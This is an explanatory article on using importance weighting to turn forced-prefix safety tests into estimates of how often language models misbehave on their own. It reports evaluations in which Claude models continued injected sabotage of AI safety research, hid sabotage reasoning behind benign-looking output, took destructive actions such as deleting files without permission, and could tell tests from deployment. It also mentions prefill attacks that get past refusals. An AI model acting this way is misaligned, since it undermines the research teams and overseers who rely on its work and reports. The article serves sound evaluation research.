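# Estimating how often a model misbehaves on its own from tests that force its opening words

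## What a forced-prefix test measures

A forced-prefix test is a safety evaluation in which the evaluator writes the beginning of a language model's output, presents it to the model as the model's own work, and records what the model writes next. The evaluator repeats this with many beginnings and calculates the percentage that lead to harm. AI companies and government testers use the method for behaviour too rare to turn up in ordinary trials, such as an AI research assistant sabotaging the project it is working on. The percentage measures how often the model causes harm after a forced beginning, but not how often it would write such a beginning on its own. Importance weighting, an old statistical technique for learning about one distribution from samples of another, is one way to combine these two frequencies and estimate how often the harm would occur without forcing.

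### Text as a series of random draws

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the tokens so far. The software running the model draws one token from that distribution, appends it, and repeats. If x is the context (everything the model receives before its own output starts, such as the prompt and the task) and the output consists of tokens y₁ to yₙ, then the probability of the whole output is a product:

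p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Any text therefore has a probability under the model, whoever wrote it. This probability shrinks quickly as the text gets longer. A passage of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.8, has a probability of about 2 in 10 billion, and most passages of that length are far less likely. Practitioners therefore work with the log-probability, which is the sum of the logarithms of the token probabilities. For this passage, it is 100 × ln 0.8, or about −22.3.

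The on-policy rate of a harm H, written P(H), is the combined probability of all the outputs in which the model does that harm in context x. The obvious way to estimate it is to sample many outputs from the model in that context, have a judge (a person, a program or another model) decide which ones count as harmful, and divide the number of harmful outputs by the total number sampled.

Plain sampling usually misses rare harms. If a harmful behaviour occurs once in a million runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in 10,000 runs is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^10,000, or about 1%. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires about three million runs, and few evaluators can pay for that many when each run is a long programming task. Yet a model that handled ten million such tasks after release would do the harm about ten times.

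### Writing the opening for the model

A forced prefix, or prefill, is text, such as a paragraph of scheming, that an evaluator puts at the start of the model's turn for the model to continue. This works because chat software stores a conversation as one string of tokens, with markers showing where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. The model computes its next token from that string, which doesn't record who wrote the words in the model's turn.

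In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Wang, Mahajan and colleagues inserted text in three places: in the model's private reasoning, broken off mid-sentence; in roughly the first 25 words of the visible answer; or in a complete earlier turn, followed by a new user message that prompts the model to speak again. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview also distinguishes incomplete turns, which the model has to finish, from forged complete turns. Anthropic considers the incomplete kind a more powerful technique and has not generally offered it to outside users since Claude Opus 4.6. With agents, which act through software tools over many steps, the forced material is often a whole trajectory of reasoning, actions and tool results.

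Evaluators also prefill because, as Wang and colleagues point out, it is hard to get a current model to produce severe misbehaviour of its own to study. Someone other than the model therefore has to write the example.

The terms for this difference in origin come from reinforcement learning, where a "policy" is the rule a learner uses to pick its actions. A language model's policy is its distribution over text. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey of training methods, calls text sampled from the current model on-policy and text supplied from outside off-policy. The same definitions apply to testing. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) points out that if the responses in an audit come from a distribution other than the model's own, the audit measures a different quantity from the risk in deployment.

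That argument concerns audits of fixed responses drawn from a corpus. In a forced-prefix test, the opening is off-policy, but the target model (the one under test) writes the continuation itself. The continuation therefore shows how the target model really behaves after an opening it did not choose.

### The UK AI Security Institute's sabotage evaluation

The clearest example comes from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* (Kirk, Souly and colleagues, April 2026) reports tests of four of Anthropic's Claude models: Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 Preview (a pre-release version of Opus 4.7) and Mythos Preview. Each model played a research agent working inside a frontier AI company. The concern is that a misaligned agent in that position could quietly sabotage the work meant to keep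 its successors safe.

The scenarios were developed from an earlier study by the same team, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026). The team built each one from interchangeable parts: a research aim (such as reducing self-preservation in a model), an activity (such as writing synthetic training data or choosing monitors for live traffic), whether the research would alter the tested model or a different one, and whether a user was present. A second language model simulated the environment, including the output of every tool. To make the simulation convincing, the team inspected the requests that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, sends to Anthropic's servers, and imitated its tools. The 2026 suite has 297 scenarios, all requiring the tested model to complete the whole task without human help.

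The team ran two kinds of test. In the unprompted test, the model got a task with opportunities for sabotage but no encouragement to take them. For the continuation test, a separate model wrote realistic sabotage trajectories through an iterative pipeline. The team cut these at various points and gave each fragment to the target model as the history of its own task so far. Language models graded the transcripts, and people reviewed them. In the continuation test, the graders checked whether the target model disclosed and corrected the earlier sabotage or actively continued it.

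The unprompted test turned up no sabotage by any of the four models. The automated judge did flag a few transcripts, but the reviewers put these down to the judge's mistakes. In the continuation test, Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3%, and Opus 4.7 Preview in none. (A model can sometimes tell that it did not write its own history, an ability called prefill awareness, which Kirk and colleagues found to be low in all four.)

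Zero and 7% do not contradict each other. Even a thousand independent runs without misbehaviour would rule out only rates above about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. All four models could also reliably tell the Institute's scenarios from real deployment data when asked. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it, and more runs would not remove that doubt.

The 7% is much harder to interpret as evidence about unprompted behaviour. In its blog post on the evaluation, UK AISI calls the continuation results less direct evidence because the tests put models in situations that may never arise in real use. It adds that a model which continues sabotage may also be more likely to start it in some setting the scenarios missed, "but the nature of this relationship remains unclear". Anthropic published the same figures with the blunter caveat that the test is "not a direct proxy for deployment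 behaviour", since in deployment the model would have to start the sabotage itself.

### What the 7% is an average of

A little notation makes the gap exact. Let z be a prefix, the first part of a model's output, cut at some fixed length. Let r(z) be the continuation rate: the probability that the target model goes on to do harm after z. And let q be the proposal, the distribution from which the test prefixes come, which here means whatever the Institute's trajectory-writing model and cutting procedure happened to produce. For one context x, the test estimates

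average continuation rate = Σ q(z | x) r(z)

where the sum runs over all prefixes. The on-policy rate averages the same r(z) with different weights:

P(H) = Σ p(z | x) r(z)

Here p(z | x) is the probability that the target model would open with z on its own. The 7% figure weights the openings by q and also averages over the scenarios. A forecast of what Mythos Preview would do on its own must weight the openings by p.

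A model's forced-prefix rate and its on-policy rate can differ by almost any amount. Suppose a model opens with something like the Institute's sabotage fragments in one run out of 100,000, and then continues the sabotage 7% of the time. Those openings add 7 in ten million to its on-policy rate. If another model opens that way in one run out of 100 and continues just as often, the openings add 7 in ten thousand, a thousand times as much, but the forced-prefix test returns 7% for both models.

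The 7% also depends on whose prefixes the test used, so it can't be treated as a fixed property of the model and multiplied by a guess about how often sabotage starts. Anthropic found a similar dependence when it tested for a different harm, destructive actions such as deleting files or killing jobs without permission. Its researchers collected internal Claude Code sessions in which Mythos Preview or Opus 4.6 had behaved destructively, cut each session just before the act, and had both models generate the next action. Mythos Preview was less destructive than Opus 4.6 on both sets of sessions, but the size of the gap depended heavily on which model the sessions came from.

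The same experiment shows that on-policy prefixes are not enough. They must also appear in the proportions in which the target model would produce them. In some cases, a model continued an opening it had written itself, but the researchers had picked these openings because a destructive act came next. A rate measured on them is therefore a poor guide to how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use. Even with these openings, the models repeated the destructive behaviour less than half the time.

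This also makes Opus 4.7 Preview's 0% continuation rate less reassuring. The sabotage it dropped or corrected was begun by another model, in that model's style. If Opus 4.7 Preview ever began sabotage in its own way, it might continue it at a different rate.

### Uses that need no reweighting

For some purposes, the raw continuation rate is already the right number. UK AISI gives the example of a research environment where several models work together and one inherits a trajectory that another produced. The inherited text is then part of the context x, because the model would face it in real use. The evaluator wants to know whether the model notices and repairs the earlier sabotage, and the continuation test measures this, provided the test trajectories resemble the ones the model would inherit. The same is largely true when an attacker can write the start of a model's answer to get past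 its refusals. The attacker supplies the prefix, so how often the model would have written it unaided hardly matters.

Forced prefixes also produce examples of misbehavior to study. The Institute found no sabotage in the unprompted test. In the continuation test, among cases where the history contained reasoning about sabotage and the model carried on with it, Mythos Preview reasoned privately about sabotage but presented the work as benign in its visible output 65% of the time. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did this between 5% and 8% of the time. The team does not know the cause, but it would not have seen the discrepancy through plain sampling.

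Forced-prefix tests are most often used to compare models. If the prefixes stay the same, a change in the rate reflects a change in the model, apart from noise. Anthropic reported that an earlier checkpoint of Mythos Preview continued sabotage in 12% of cases, compared with 7% for the later one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that the Institute repeated the test on that model and found a rate of 1%, which the Institute judged likely to be within noise of Opus 4.7's zero. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 explains that absolute scores from the company's broad behavioural audits are also useful mainly for comparing models, because they depend on the mix of scenarios as much as on the model.

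Even comparisons between models can mislead, depending on where the prefixes came from. In the Mythos Preview audit, Anthropic reused real sessions in which Opus 4.6 and early versions of Mythos Preview had misbehaved. It acknowledged that a model that misbehaves just as badly in other situations would look better than it should.

A ranking by continuation rate also leaves out how often each model starts sabotage on its own. Suppose model A continues sabotage in 7% of forced-prefix tests but starts it only once in a million ordinary runs, while model B continues it in 1% of tests and starts it once in ten thousand runs. A's rate on the test is seven times B's. But if each model continues its own openings as often as it continues the test's, B would carry out sabotage on its own about 14 times as often as A.

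## How reweighting turns forced-prefix results into a rate

Importance weighting estimates the on-policy rate P(H) from the results of a forced-prefix test. It weights each result by how often the target model would produce that opening, divided by how often the test used it.

Kahn and Mann (1957) explained the idea with dice in *Monte Carlo*, a paper for the RAND Corporation. The chance of throwing a total of three with two fair dice is 1 in 18. If both dice are loaded so that a one and a two each come up a third of the time, twice as often as with fair dice, a total of three comes up in 2 throws out of 9. That is four times too often, so the experimenter counts each one as a quarter of a success. The estimate is still right on average, and its percentage error is smaller because a total of three is no longer so rare. Kahn and Mann stress that the factor of a quarter is easy to work out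 even when the probability of a total of three is not. Similarly, an evaluator who can't calculate P(H) for a language model can often calculate how likely the model is to write a particular opening.

### From whole outputs to prefixes

Let h(y) be 1 if the judge counts the output y as harmful and 0 if not. By definition,

P(H) = Σ p(y | x) h(y)

where the sum runs over every output the model could write in context x. Cut each output after the same number of tokens, and call the part before the cut z and the rest u. (An output that ends before the cut is a prefix with nothing after it, and its continuation rate is either 0 or 1.) The model writes one token at a time, so the probability of the output splits at the cut:

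p(y | x) = p(z | x) × p(u | x, z)

All the outputs that begin with z share the factor p(z | x). Grouping them together gives

P(H) = Σ p(z | x) × [ Σ p(u | x, z) h(z, u) ]

with the outer sum over prefixes and the inner sum over everything that could follow. The bracket is the probability that the model does harm once it has written z, which is r(z). Hence P(H) = Σ p(z | x) r(z).

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) write the same relation one token at a time in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. The chance of harm after a given prefix is the average of the chances after each possible next token, weighted by that token's probability. Before the model has written anything, this chance is P(H). The evaluator has to sample because the full sum has too many terms to compute. Even GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, has about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token outputs.

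In a forced-prefix test the sample comes from the proposal q, not from p. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(z | x) allows for that:

P(H) = Σ q(z | x) × [p(z | x) / q(z | x)] × r(z) = average over q of w(z) r(z)

The ratio in the bracket is the importance weight, w(z). The identity is exact as long as q gives nonzero probability to every opening that contributes to the sum.

### Why the continuation needs no weight

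If some other source wrote the whole output, the weight would have to cover all of it. In a forced-prefix test the target model writes everything after z, so the continuation has the same probability in the numerator and the denominator:

[p(z | x) p(u | x, z)] / [q(z | x) p(u | x, z)] = p(z | x) / q(z | x)

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses this cancellation in a technique called model switching. A version of the target model altered to be less safe writes the first tokens, and the unaltered model writes the rest. Switching early reduces the error of the estimate, because every token from the altered model multiplies the weight by another ratio. If the altered model writes only the first 20 tokens of a 2,000-token answer, the weight is a product of 20 ratios instead of 2,000.

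The cancellation requires the target model to write the continuation with the same context and sampling settings as in the situation of interest. If the evaluator puts the forced text in an earlier, completed turn and adds a new user message, the continuation rate is measured in a different context. The identity holds no matter who wrote the prefix. If a model treats a clumsy opening as someone else's work and behaves better after it, it would behave just as well in the rare run where it wrote those exact words itself.

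An agent's history also contains tool results, which the model did not write. Reinforcement learning has the same structure, with an environment that responds to each action. *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Precup, Sutton and Singh, 2000) uses weights that contain only the probabilities of the actions. The environment's probabilities cancel because it responds to a given action in the same way regardless of which policy chose it. This also works for a forced agent trajectory if the tool results came from the environment the target model would face. If the model that wrote the trajectory also made up the tool results, their probabilities don't cancel, and the evaluator would need to know how likely the environment was to return them.

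### The estimator and its condition

In practice, the evaluator draws N prefixes from q, lets the target model continue each one, and computes

estimate of P(H) = (1/N) Σ w(zᵢ) hᵢ

where hᵢ is 1 if the judge finds harm in trial i and 0 otherwise. The evaluator can also run several continuations from each prefix and use the share that were harmful in place of hᵢ. Kahn and Mann recommend a more extreme version of this for the dice: once the first die shows a one, record 1/6, the known chance of a two, and don't bother to throw the second. Nobody knows r(z) exactly for a language model, but more continuations bring the measured share closer to it.

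The estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the whole test equals P(H), provided q(z | x) is positive wherever p(z | x) r(z) is positive. The test must therefore have some chance of including every opening from which the target model might do harm. Yang and colleagues state this condition for whole outputs. Angell and colleagues use a stricter condition, that q be positive wherever p is, and they can guarantee it by mixing some of the target model's own next-token distribution into the proposal at every step. The weaker condition lets an evaluator leave out harmless openings, but the evaluator may not know which openings are harmless before testing them. Even when the estimator is unbiased, a single estimate can be inaccurate because a few very large weights can dominate it.

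Physicists developed the method to simulate radiation shields, which very few particles get through. Andral (2022), in *An attempt to trace the birth of importance sampling*, finds the formula in a June 1949 paper by Herman Kahn. Kahn and Gerald Goertzel first called the method quota sampling, and Goertzel later suggested the name importance sampling. The statistician W. Edwards Deming pointed out at the time that survey researchers had been doing something similar for years. Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, gave the survey version its best-known form, which weights each sampled unit in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. Statisticians now call this inverse-probability weighting. Dividing by q weights prefixes in the same way, and multiplying by p then gives each opening the frequency it has in the target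 model's own output. Precup and colleagues brought the ratio p/q into off-policy evaluation, which estimates how well one policy would perform from data that another policy generated.

### An example with three kinds of opening

Suppose a model's openings fall into three kinds. In kind a the model starts the task normally, in kind b it considers a careless shortcut, and in kind c it plans sabotage. To keep the arithmetic simple, we treat each kind as a single prefix.

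| Kind of opening | p(z \| x) | r(z) | p × r | q(z \| x) | w(z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: normal work | 0.989 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
| b: careless shortcut | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.0002 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| c: planned sabotage | 0.001 | 0.4 | 0.0004 | 0.5 | 0.002 |

Left to itself, the model does harm in 0.0002 + 0.0004 = 0.0006 of its runs, or 6 in 10,000.

Suppose an evaluator runs 1,000 forced-prefix trials, half with b and half with c. On average, 10 of the b trials and 200 of the c trials end in harm. The raw continuation rate is 210 out of 1,000, or 21%, which is 350 times the on-policy rate. Applying the weights gives (10 × 0.02 + 200 × 0.002) / 1,000 = 0.0006, which equals the on-policy rate. The weights also change how much each opening appears to contribute. Planned sabotage (c) accounts for 95% of the harmful continuations in the test but only two-thirds of the harm the model does unforced.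 If the evaluator ran 1,000 unforced trials instead, there would be about a 55% chance of seeing no harmful output.

If the evaluator forces only c, then q(c) is 1, the weight is 0.001, and the estimate is 0.4 × 0.001 = 0.0004. The estimate misses a third of P(H), and more trials won't fix this because the test never includes b. Leaving out a causes no error here because r(a) is exactly zero. If normal-looking openings led to harm once in a thousand runs, they would add 0.000989 and P(H) would be about 0.0016, but the test on b and c would still give 0.0006.

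Precup and colleagues also describe a version of the estimator that divides by the sum of the weights instead of by N. It is biased but often more stable, and it needs the stricter condition that q be positive wherever p is. In the 1,000 trials above, the weights add up to 11 and the weighted count of harms is 0.6, so this version gives 0.6/11, or 5.5%. That is the rate of harm among runs that open with b or c, about 91 times P(H). An evaluator who deliberately tests only suspicious openings should therefore divide by N.

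### What the evaluator has to know about the prefixes

The full estimator needs prefixes drawn at random from a source with computable probabilities, such as a model whose token probabilities the evaluator can read. Angell and colleagues used the target model with its internal activations shifted so that it refused less often. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, trained a copy of the target model to cheat on programming problems and used the opening words of that copy's reasoning as prefixes. In both cases the evaluator can divide the prefix's probability under the target model by its probability under the source. The source's probability has to reflect how it produced the text. If the evaluator told a model to write a plausible plan for sabotage, q is that model's distribution given those instructions, so the denominator must be computed with the instructions included.

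Many tests use one or a few fixed strings instead, such as a sentence of scheming that a researcher composed. There is then no random draw to correct for, but the evaluator can still compute p(z | x) for each string and measure r(z). Since every term in P(H) = Σ p(z | x) r(z) is zero or positive, any part of the sum is a lower bound:

P(H) ≥ Σ p(z | x) r(z), summed over the tested strings

The strings can differ in length, but no string's token sequence may be the beginning of another's. If the list contains both "I'll skip the tests" and "I'll skip the tests and report a pass", every run that opens with the longer string also opens with the shorter one, and the sum counts it twice. Because r(z) is an estimate, a cautious evaluator uses the lower end of its confidence interval in the sum. In the example, forcing only c is a test of this type, and it gives 0.0004, a valid lower bound on 0.0006.

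Researchers already use bounds like this for events they can check string by string. *BEAVER* (2025) arranges a model's possible responses in a tree, with a token and its probability on every branch. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of that response, and adding up the finished responses that have the property of interest gives a lower bound. Adding the probability of the unexplored part of the tree gives an upper bound. For forced prefixes, the upper bound is usually too loose to be useful. If an evaluator has tested only c, the untested openings have a combined probability of 0.999, so the evaluator can conclude only that P(H) is at most 0.9994.

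The lower bound can be informative about events that plain sampling would miss. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) computes one for the event that a model reproduces a passage from a memorised book with at most five token edits. With computation equivalent to about 20 samples, the search found some passages that would not have turned up in 100,000 attempts. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) computes a lower bound for the same kind of event, and an upper bound from a running total of the probability in the promising branches its search abandons. Memorised text suits this approach because the probability is concentrated in a few nearly identical strings. But a plan to sabotage a project can be worded in a vast number of ways, and a handful of them may account for almost none of the total probability.

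Weights can't be computed for prefixes when the probability that their source would produce them is unknown. A researcher may have edited the prefixes by hand, collected them from old transcripts without recording how, or generated them with a model whose provider doesn't reveal token probabilities. The sabotage trajectories in the UK AI Security Institute's continuation test raise the same difficulty. If the pipeline that produced them rewrote a passage several times, the token probabilities of the last draft don't give the probability that the whole process would end with that text.

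In other fields, analysts sometimes estimate the missing probabilities. In *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, Ozolcer and Bae (2025) wanted to know how an AI health coach would do under different rules for using its tools, so they fitted a statistical model to its logs to estimate how likely it had been to make each choice. The coach had only eight options at every turn (one of three tools or none, in a concise or detailed style), so they could fit the model with only 280 rated turns. A 50-token prefix has more alternatives than any log could cover. Tree backup, a method from Precup and colleagues, doesn't use the source's probabilities, but it relies on the same situations recurring in the data, and long passages of text rarely repeat.

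The lower bound still holds, because it doesn't depend on q. Drawing strings uniformly at random from the collection gives only the same lower bound. With M distinct strings, q is 1/M and the weight is M × p(z | x), so the average of w(z) r(z) is the sum of p(z | x) r(z) over the collection.

### When the evaluator keeps only the prefixes that worked

Evaluators often generate many prefixes and keep those that produced harm, which seems a sensible way to save money. But it changes the proposal. If a prefix z drawn from q has probability s(z) of surviving the selection, and S is the share of all draws that survive, the kept prefixes follow a new distribution:

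q′(z | x) = q(z | x) × s(z) / S

The correct weight is p(z | x) / q′(z | x), which equals the old weight multiplied by S / s(z). Kahn and Mann make the same kind of correction in a technique they call Russian roulette, which discards some simulated particles at random and gives the rest extra weight to compensate for their chance of being discarded.

In the three-kind example, suppose the evaluator forces b and c equally often, then retests only the prefixes that led to harm. Out of 1,000 prefixes, about 10 copies of b and 200 copies of c remain, and the second test has a raw continuation rate of 38%. The original weights give an estimate of 0.00078, which is 30% too high. The corrected weights, 0.21 for b and 0.00105 for c, bring it back to 0.0006. But to compute them, the evaluator needs s(z), which in this case is r(z), the quantity the test is supposed to measure. It is easier to use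 the first round and count every trial that did not lead to harm as a zero, because the original estimator then needs no correction.

The bias can be far larger when the prefixes come from the target model's own misbehaviour, which is how Anthropic selected the openings for its test of destructive actions. Here q equals p before selection, so all the original weights are 1. Of the example model's harmful unforced runs, a third open with b and two-thirds with c. Rerunning the model from those openings produces harm 27% of the time, even though they are all on-policy. In the correction factor, S is now the share of unforced runs that were harmful, which is P(H). Making the correction therefore requires a record of how many runs it took to find the harmful ones, and an evaluator with that record already has an estimate of P(H) from plain sampling.

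EleutherAI faced a milder form of the problem. It used reasoning only from attempts in which the trained copy went on to cheat, which were about 34% of the total. So q should be the copy's distribution over prefixes given that it cheats. This is the ordinary probability of each prefix multiplied by the ratio of the chance of cheating after that prefix to the overall chance of cheating. EleutherAI measured this ratio on a subset of problems and found values between 0.78 and 1.24, averaging 0.98. The ratio was close to 1 because the copy was about as likely to cheat after one of its openings as after another. EleutherAI ignored the selection, which on those figures made individual weights at most 22% too small or 24% too large. That is a minor error for a quantity that varied by many orders of magnitude over the experiment. In the three-kind example, by contrast, ignoring the selection makes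 the weight for b more than ten times too small.

If a researcher selects openings on unrecorded grounds, such as a sense of which ones look realistic, s(z) is unknown and only the lower bound is available. The evaluator may choose the openings for that bound in any way, including by how much harm they caused in a trial run, but must then measure r(z) again on fresh continuations. An opening may have caused a lot of harm in the trial run partly by chance, so reusing those results could push the supposed lower bound above the true rate.

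## Computing the probability of a prefix

The full estimator and the lower bound both require p(z | x), the probability that the target model, as deployed, opens with the prefix z. An evaluator who has the model's weights can compute its logarithm without sampling, by running the model once over the context and the prefix and adding up the log-probabilities of the prefix tokens.

Log probabilities computed with natural logarithms are measured in nats. An error of one nat in the total makes the weight wrong by a factor of e, or about 2.7. Errors too small to notice on one token can add up to several nats over a long prefix.

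### Matching the context and the sampler

The text before the prefix has to match the text used in deployment token for token. It includes the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the descriptions of any tools, and the chat template, which supplies the markers and line breaks around each turn. If any of these differ, the evaluator computes the probability for a different context, and the result may be far from the probability in deployment. Angell and colleagues found that just rephrasing a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

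The sampling software then reshapes the model's distribution. A temperature T raises every probability to the power 1/T and divides by the total over the vocabulary:

p_T(v) = p(v)^(1/T) / Σ p(u)^(1/T)

Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.095 and 0.005. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and divides it by the sum of the squares, which lowers the last one from 0.5% to about 0.003%. If every step had this distribution, an evaluator who skipped the division would underestimate the probability of a 50-token prefix by a factor of about 22,000. The division requires the probabilities of all tokens at each step, not just the token in the prefix.

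Many systems also truncate the distribution. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches p. All other tokens get a probability of zero. With top-p at 0.99, the third token in the example is impossible, and so is any prefix that contains it at that point. According to Anthropic's developer guide *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, Claude 4.7 and later models accept only a top-p value of 0.99.

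A cut-off of 1% applies at every token, so its effect accumulates over a prefix. If a model wrote 100 tokens without truncation, the chance that at least one fell outside the top 99% could be as high as 63%. The chance is probably higher for a prefix by another author, since it contains more tokens that are unlikely under the target model. Many forced prefixes therefore have a weight of zero, however much harm follows them. For the other prefixes, truncation slightly raises the probability of each token, which can multiply the probability of a 100-token prefix by up to 2.7. A weight of zero applies only to one exact wording, and the model may still express the same plan in other words.

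The proposal's probabilities need the same treatment, and the software doesn't always report them correctly. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that version 1 of vLLM, a popular program for generating text, could not directly return the adjusted probabilities it had sampled from, so they modified it. A watermark can cause a similar discrepancy. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) list several Claude models whose text carries one. Some watermarks favour certain tokens, in which case the model's raw probabilities would not quite describe the text users receive.

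### One string, several token sequences

The model assigns probabilities to sequences of tokens, and the same words can be split into tokens in several ways. "Sabotage" might be a single token, or "sab" followed by "otage". The tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, always returns the same split for the same text, called the canonical one. A model can also generate the other splits, and *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) notes that models give each of them a small nonzero probability.

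The probability of a string is the sum of the probabilities of all its splits into tokens. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) proves that computing this sum exactly is #P-hard, so no efficient method is known. As *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization* (2025) points out, any part of the sum is a lower bound on the total, so the probability of the canonical split alone is a lower bound.

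The bound is usually close to the full sum. In *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) estimated the full sum for a range of models and datasets. In most cases, ignoring the other splits changed the log-probability by no more than 0.5%, although the gap was larger for text with long, complex words. For a prefix with a log-probability of −200, a 0.5% change is one nat, which changes the probability itself by a factor of 2.7.

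If the source and the target share a tokeniser, the evaluator can avoid the problem by saving the token IDs that the source sampled and forcing exactly those. The weight then compares the two models on the same sequence, and no sum is needed. An evaluator who saves only the text and tokenises it again may force a different sequence from the one sampled.

If the source and target use different tokenisers, the evaluator can compare only strings, and has to divide one approximate string probability by another. Both are lower bounds, so the ratio can be too high or too low. Where the prefix ends also matters. If the source's last token ends at "sabot" but the target writes "sabotage" as one token, the target will almost never write "sabot" and then "age", so the prefix gets a tiny score even if the target often writes the whole word. Ending the prefix at the end of a word, before the space, avoids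 most of this problem, because many tokenisers attach the space to the next word.

The total log-probability of a given string is comparable between models with different tokenisers, but the average per token is not, because the tokenisers can split the string into different numbers of tokens. For example, Anthropic says Claude Haiku 5.5 splits the same text into more tokens than Haiku 4.5 did.

### Models that reason first

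Many current models write private reasoning before the visible answer, and on some, such as Claude Opus 5.5, users cannot turn it off. Forcing the start of such a model's answer with no reasoning before it puts the model in a state it never reaches in use. The true probability of that state is therefore zero, even if the probability computed for the prefix looks reasonable.

The relevant quantity for an answer prefix z is an average over everything the model might have thought first. If t is the reasoning, then

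p(z | x) = Σ p(t | x) p(z | x, t)

An evaluator can estimate the prefix's overall probability by sampling many reasoning texts from the target model, computing the probability of z after each, and averaging these probabilities (not their logarithms). But the average can depend on rare reasoning texts. Suppose the model plans a deception in one reasoning text in a thousand, and a deceptive opening has a probability of 0.01 after those texts and 10⁻¹² after all the others. Its overall probability is about 10⁻⁵. A sample of 100 reasoning texts has a 90% chance of including none with the plan, in which case the estimate is ten million times too small.

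The evaluator has to estimate the continuation rate from the same situations, in which the model has reached z through its own reasoning, and give more weight to the reasoning that makes z likely.

Forcing the start of the reasoning instead, as EleutherAI did, and letting the target model finish both the reasoning and the answer is easier. The prefix then comes first in the output, so the ordinary score applies. When a proposal model writes the whole output, Angell and colleagues suggest weighting the reasoning and the answer together, even if the judge sees only the answer. They tested their method only on models that don't reason and left this extension to future work.

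### Actions and tool results

For an agent's trajectory, the evaluator keeps the tool results in the context but sums the log-probabilities of only the model's tokens. Angell and colleagues propose the same for conversations, where a simulator writes the user's turns and only the model's turns count toward the weight.

This works only if the results came from the environment the target model would face, and the full weight shows what happens otherwise. Let aₜ be the model's action at step t, including any reasoning, and oₜ the result that follows. If e is the environment in deployment and e′ is whatever supplied the results in the test, the full weight is

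w = Π [p(aₜ | history) / q(aₜ | history)] × Π [e(oₜ | history) / e′(oₜ | history)]

The second product equals 1 when e and e′ are the same. But suppose a model invented the history, including a log in which every software test passes, when the real tests would fail. Then e is zero at that step, so the target model could never have reached this history, however natural the actions in it look.

For tools that always return the same result, an evaluator can detect such cases by running the recorded commands again. It is better to let the source model work in the real environment, or a copy of it, from the start. If a language model simulates the tools, as in the UK AI Security Institute's scenarios, the same simulator with the same instructions must respond to both the source and target models. The terms then cancel, and the estimate is a rate of harm inside the simulation.

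### When sampling and scoring software disagree

Two programs can load identical weights and still compute different token probabilities. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions affects the total. *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning* (2025) traces the differences to the order in which programs sum attention scores, the lower precision at which some store intermediate results, and the way they merge operations. Even the same program can compute different probabilities when the number of requests it processes at once changes.

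Most of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning, where one program usually generates text and another trains on it. Yao and colleagues compared vLLM with FSDP, a training library, and found extreme cases in which one gave a token a probability of about 1 and the other gave it about 0. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports a small average gap, but the log-probabilities of single tokens differed by nearly one nat. In one sentence, the two programs gave the highest probability to different next tokens.

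How much the computed log-probabilities differ between programs depends heavily on the model's architecture. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the log-probabilities of likely next tokens in vLLM and Transformers, another common library, at 6,000 positions. The gaps had a standard deviation of 0.079 nats for a conventional model and 0.336 for a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks. A small rounding difference can send a token to a different sub-network, and the two programs used the same sub-networks in every layer at only 8% of positions.

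Yu and colleagues also show that the same disturbance changes the probabilities of unlikely tokens by a larger proportion. A shift of 0.3 in the log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), changes the probability of a 99% token by about 0.35% but that of a 1% token by about 35%. Forced prefixes contain many unlikely tokens, so the errors in their computed probabilities are probably larger than for text the model writes itself.

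How far these errors distort a weight depends on whether they cancel:

| Error per token | Weight wrong after 50 tokens by a factor of | After 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Steady, 0.01 nats | 1.6 | 150 |
| Steady, 0.02 nats | 2.7 | 22,000 |
| Independent, typically 0.05 nats | about 1.4 | about 3 |

A steady error of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 5 nats over 500 tokens, which puts the computed probability off by a factor of about 150. Independent errors partly cancel, so their total grows with the square root of the length. If they are typically 0.05 nats per token, the total over 500 tokens is typically about 1.1 nats, or a factor of 3 in either direction. Testing more prefixes does not completely remove this error. If the total error follows a normal distribution, the overestimates outweigh the underestimates and raise the average weight by a factor of about 1.9.

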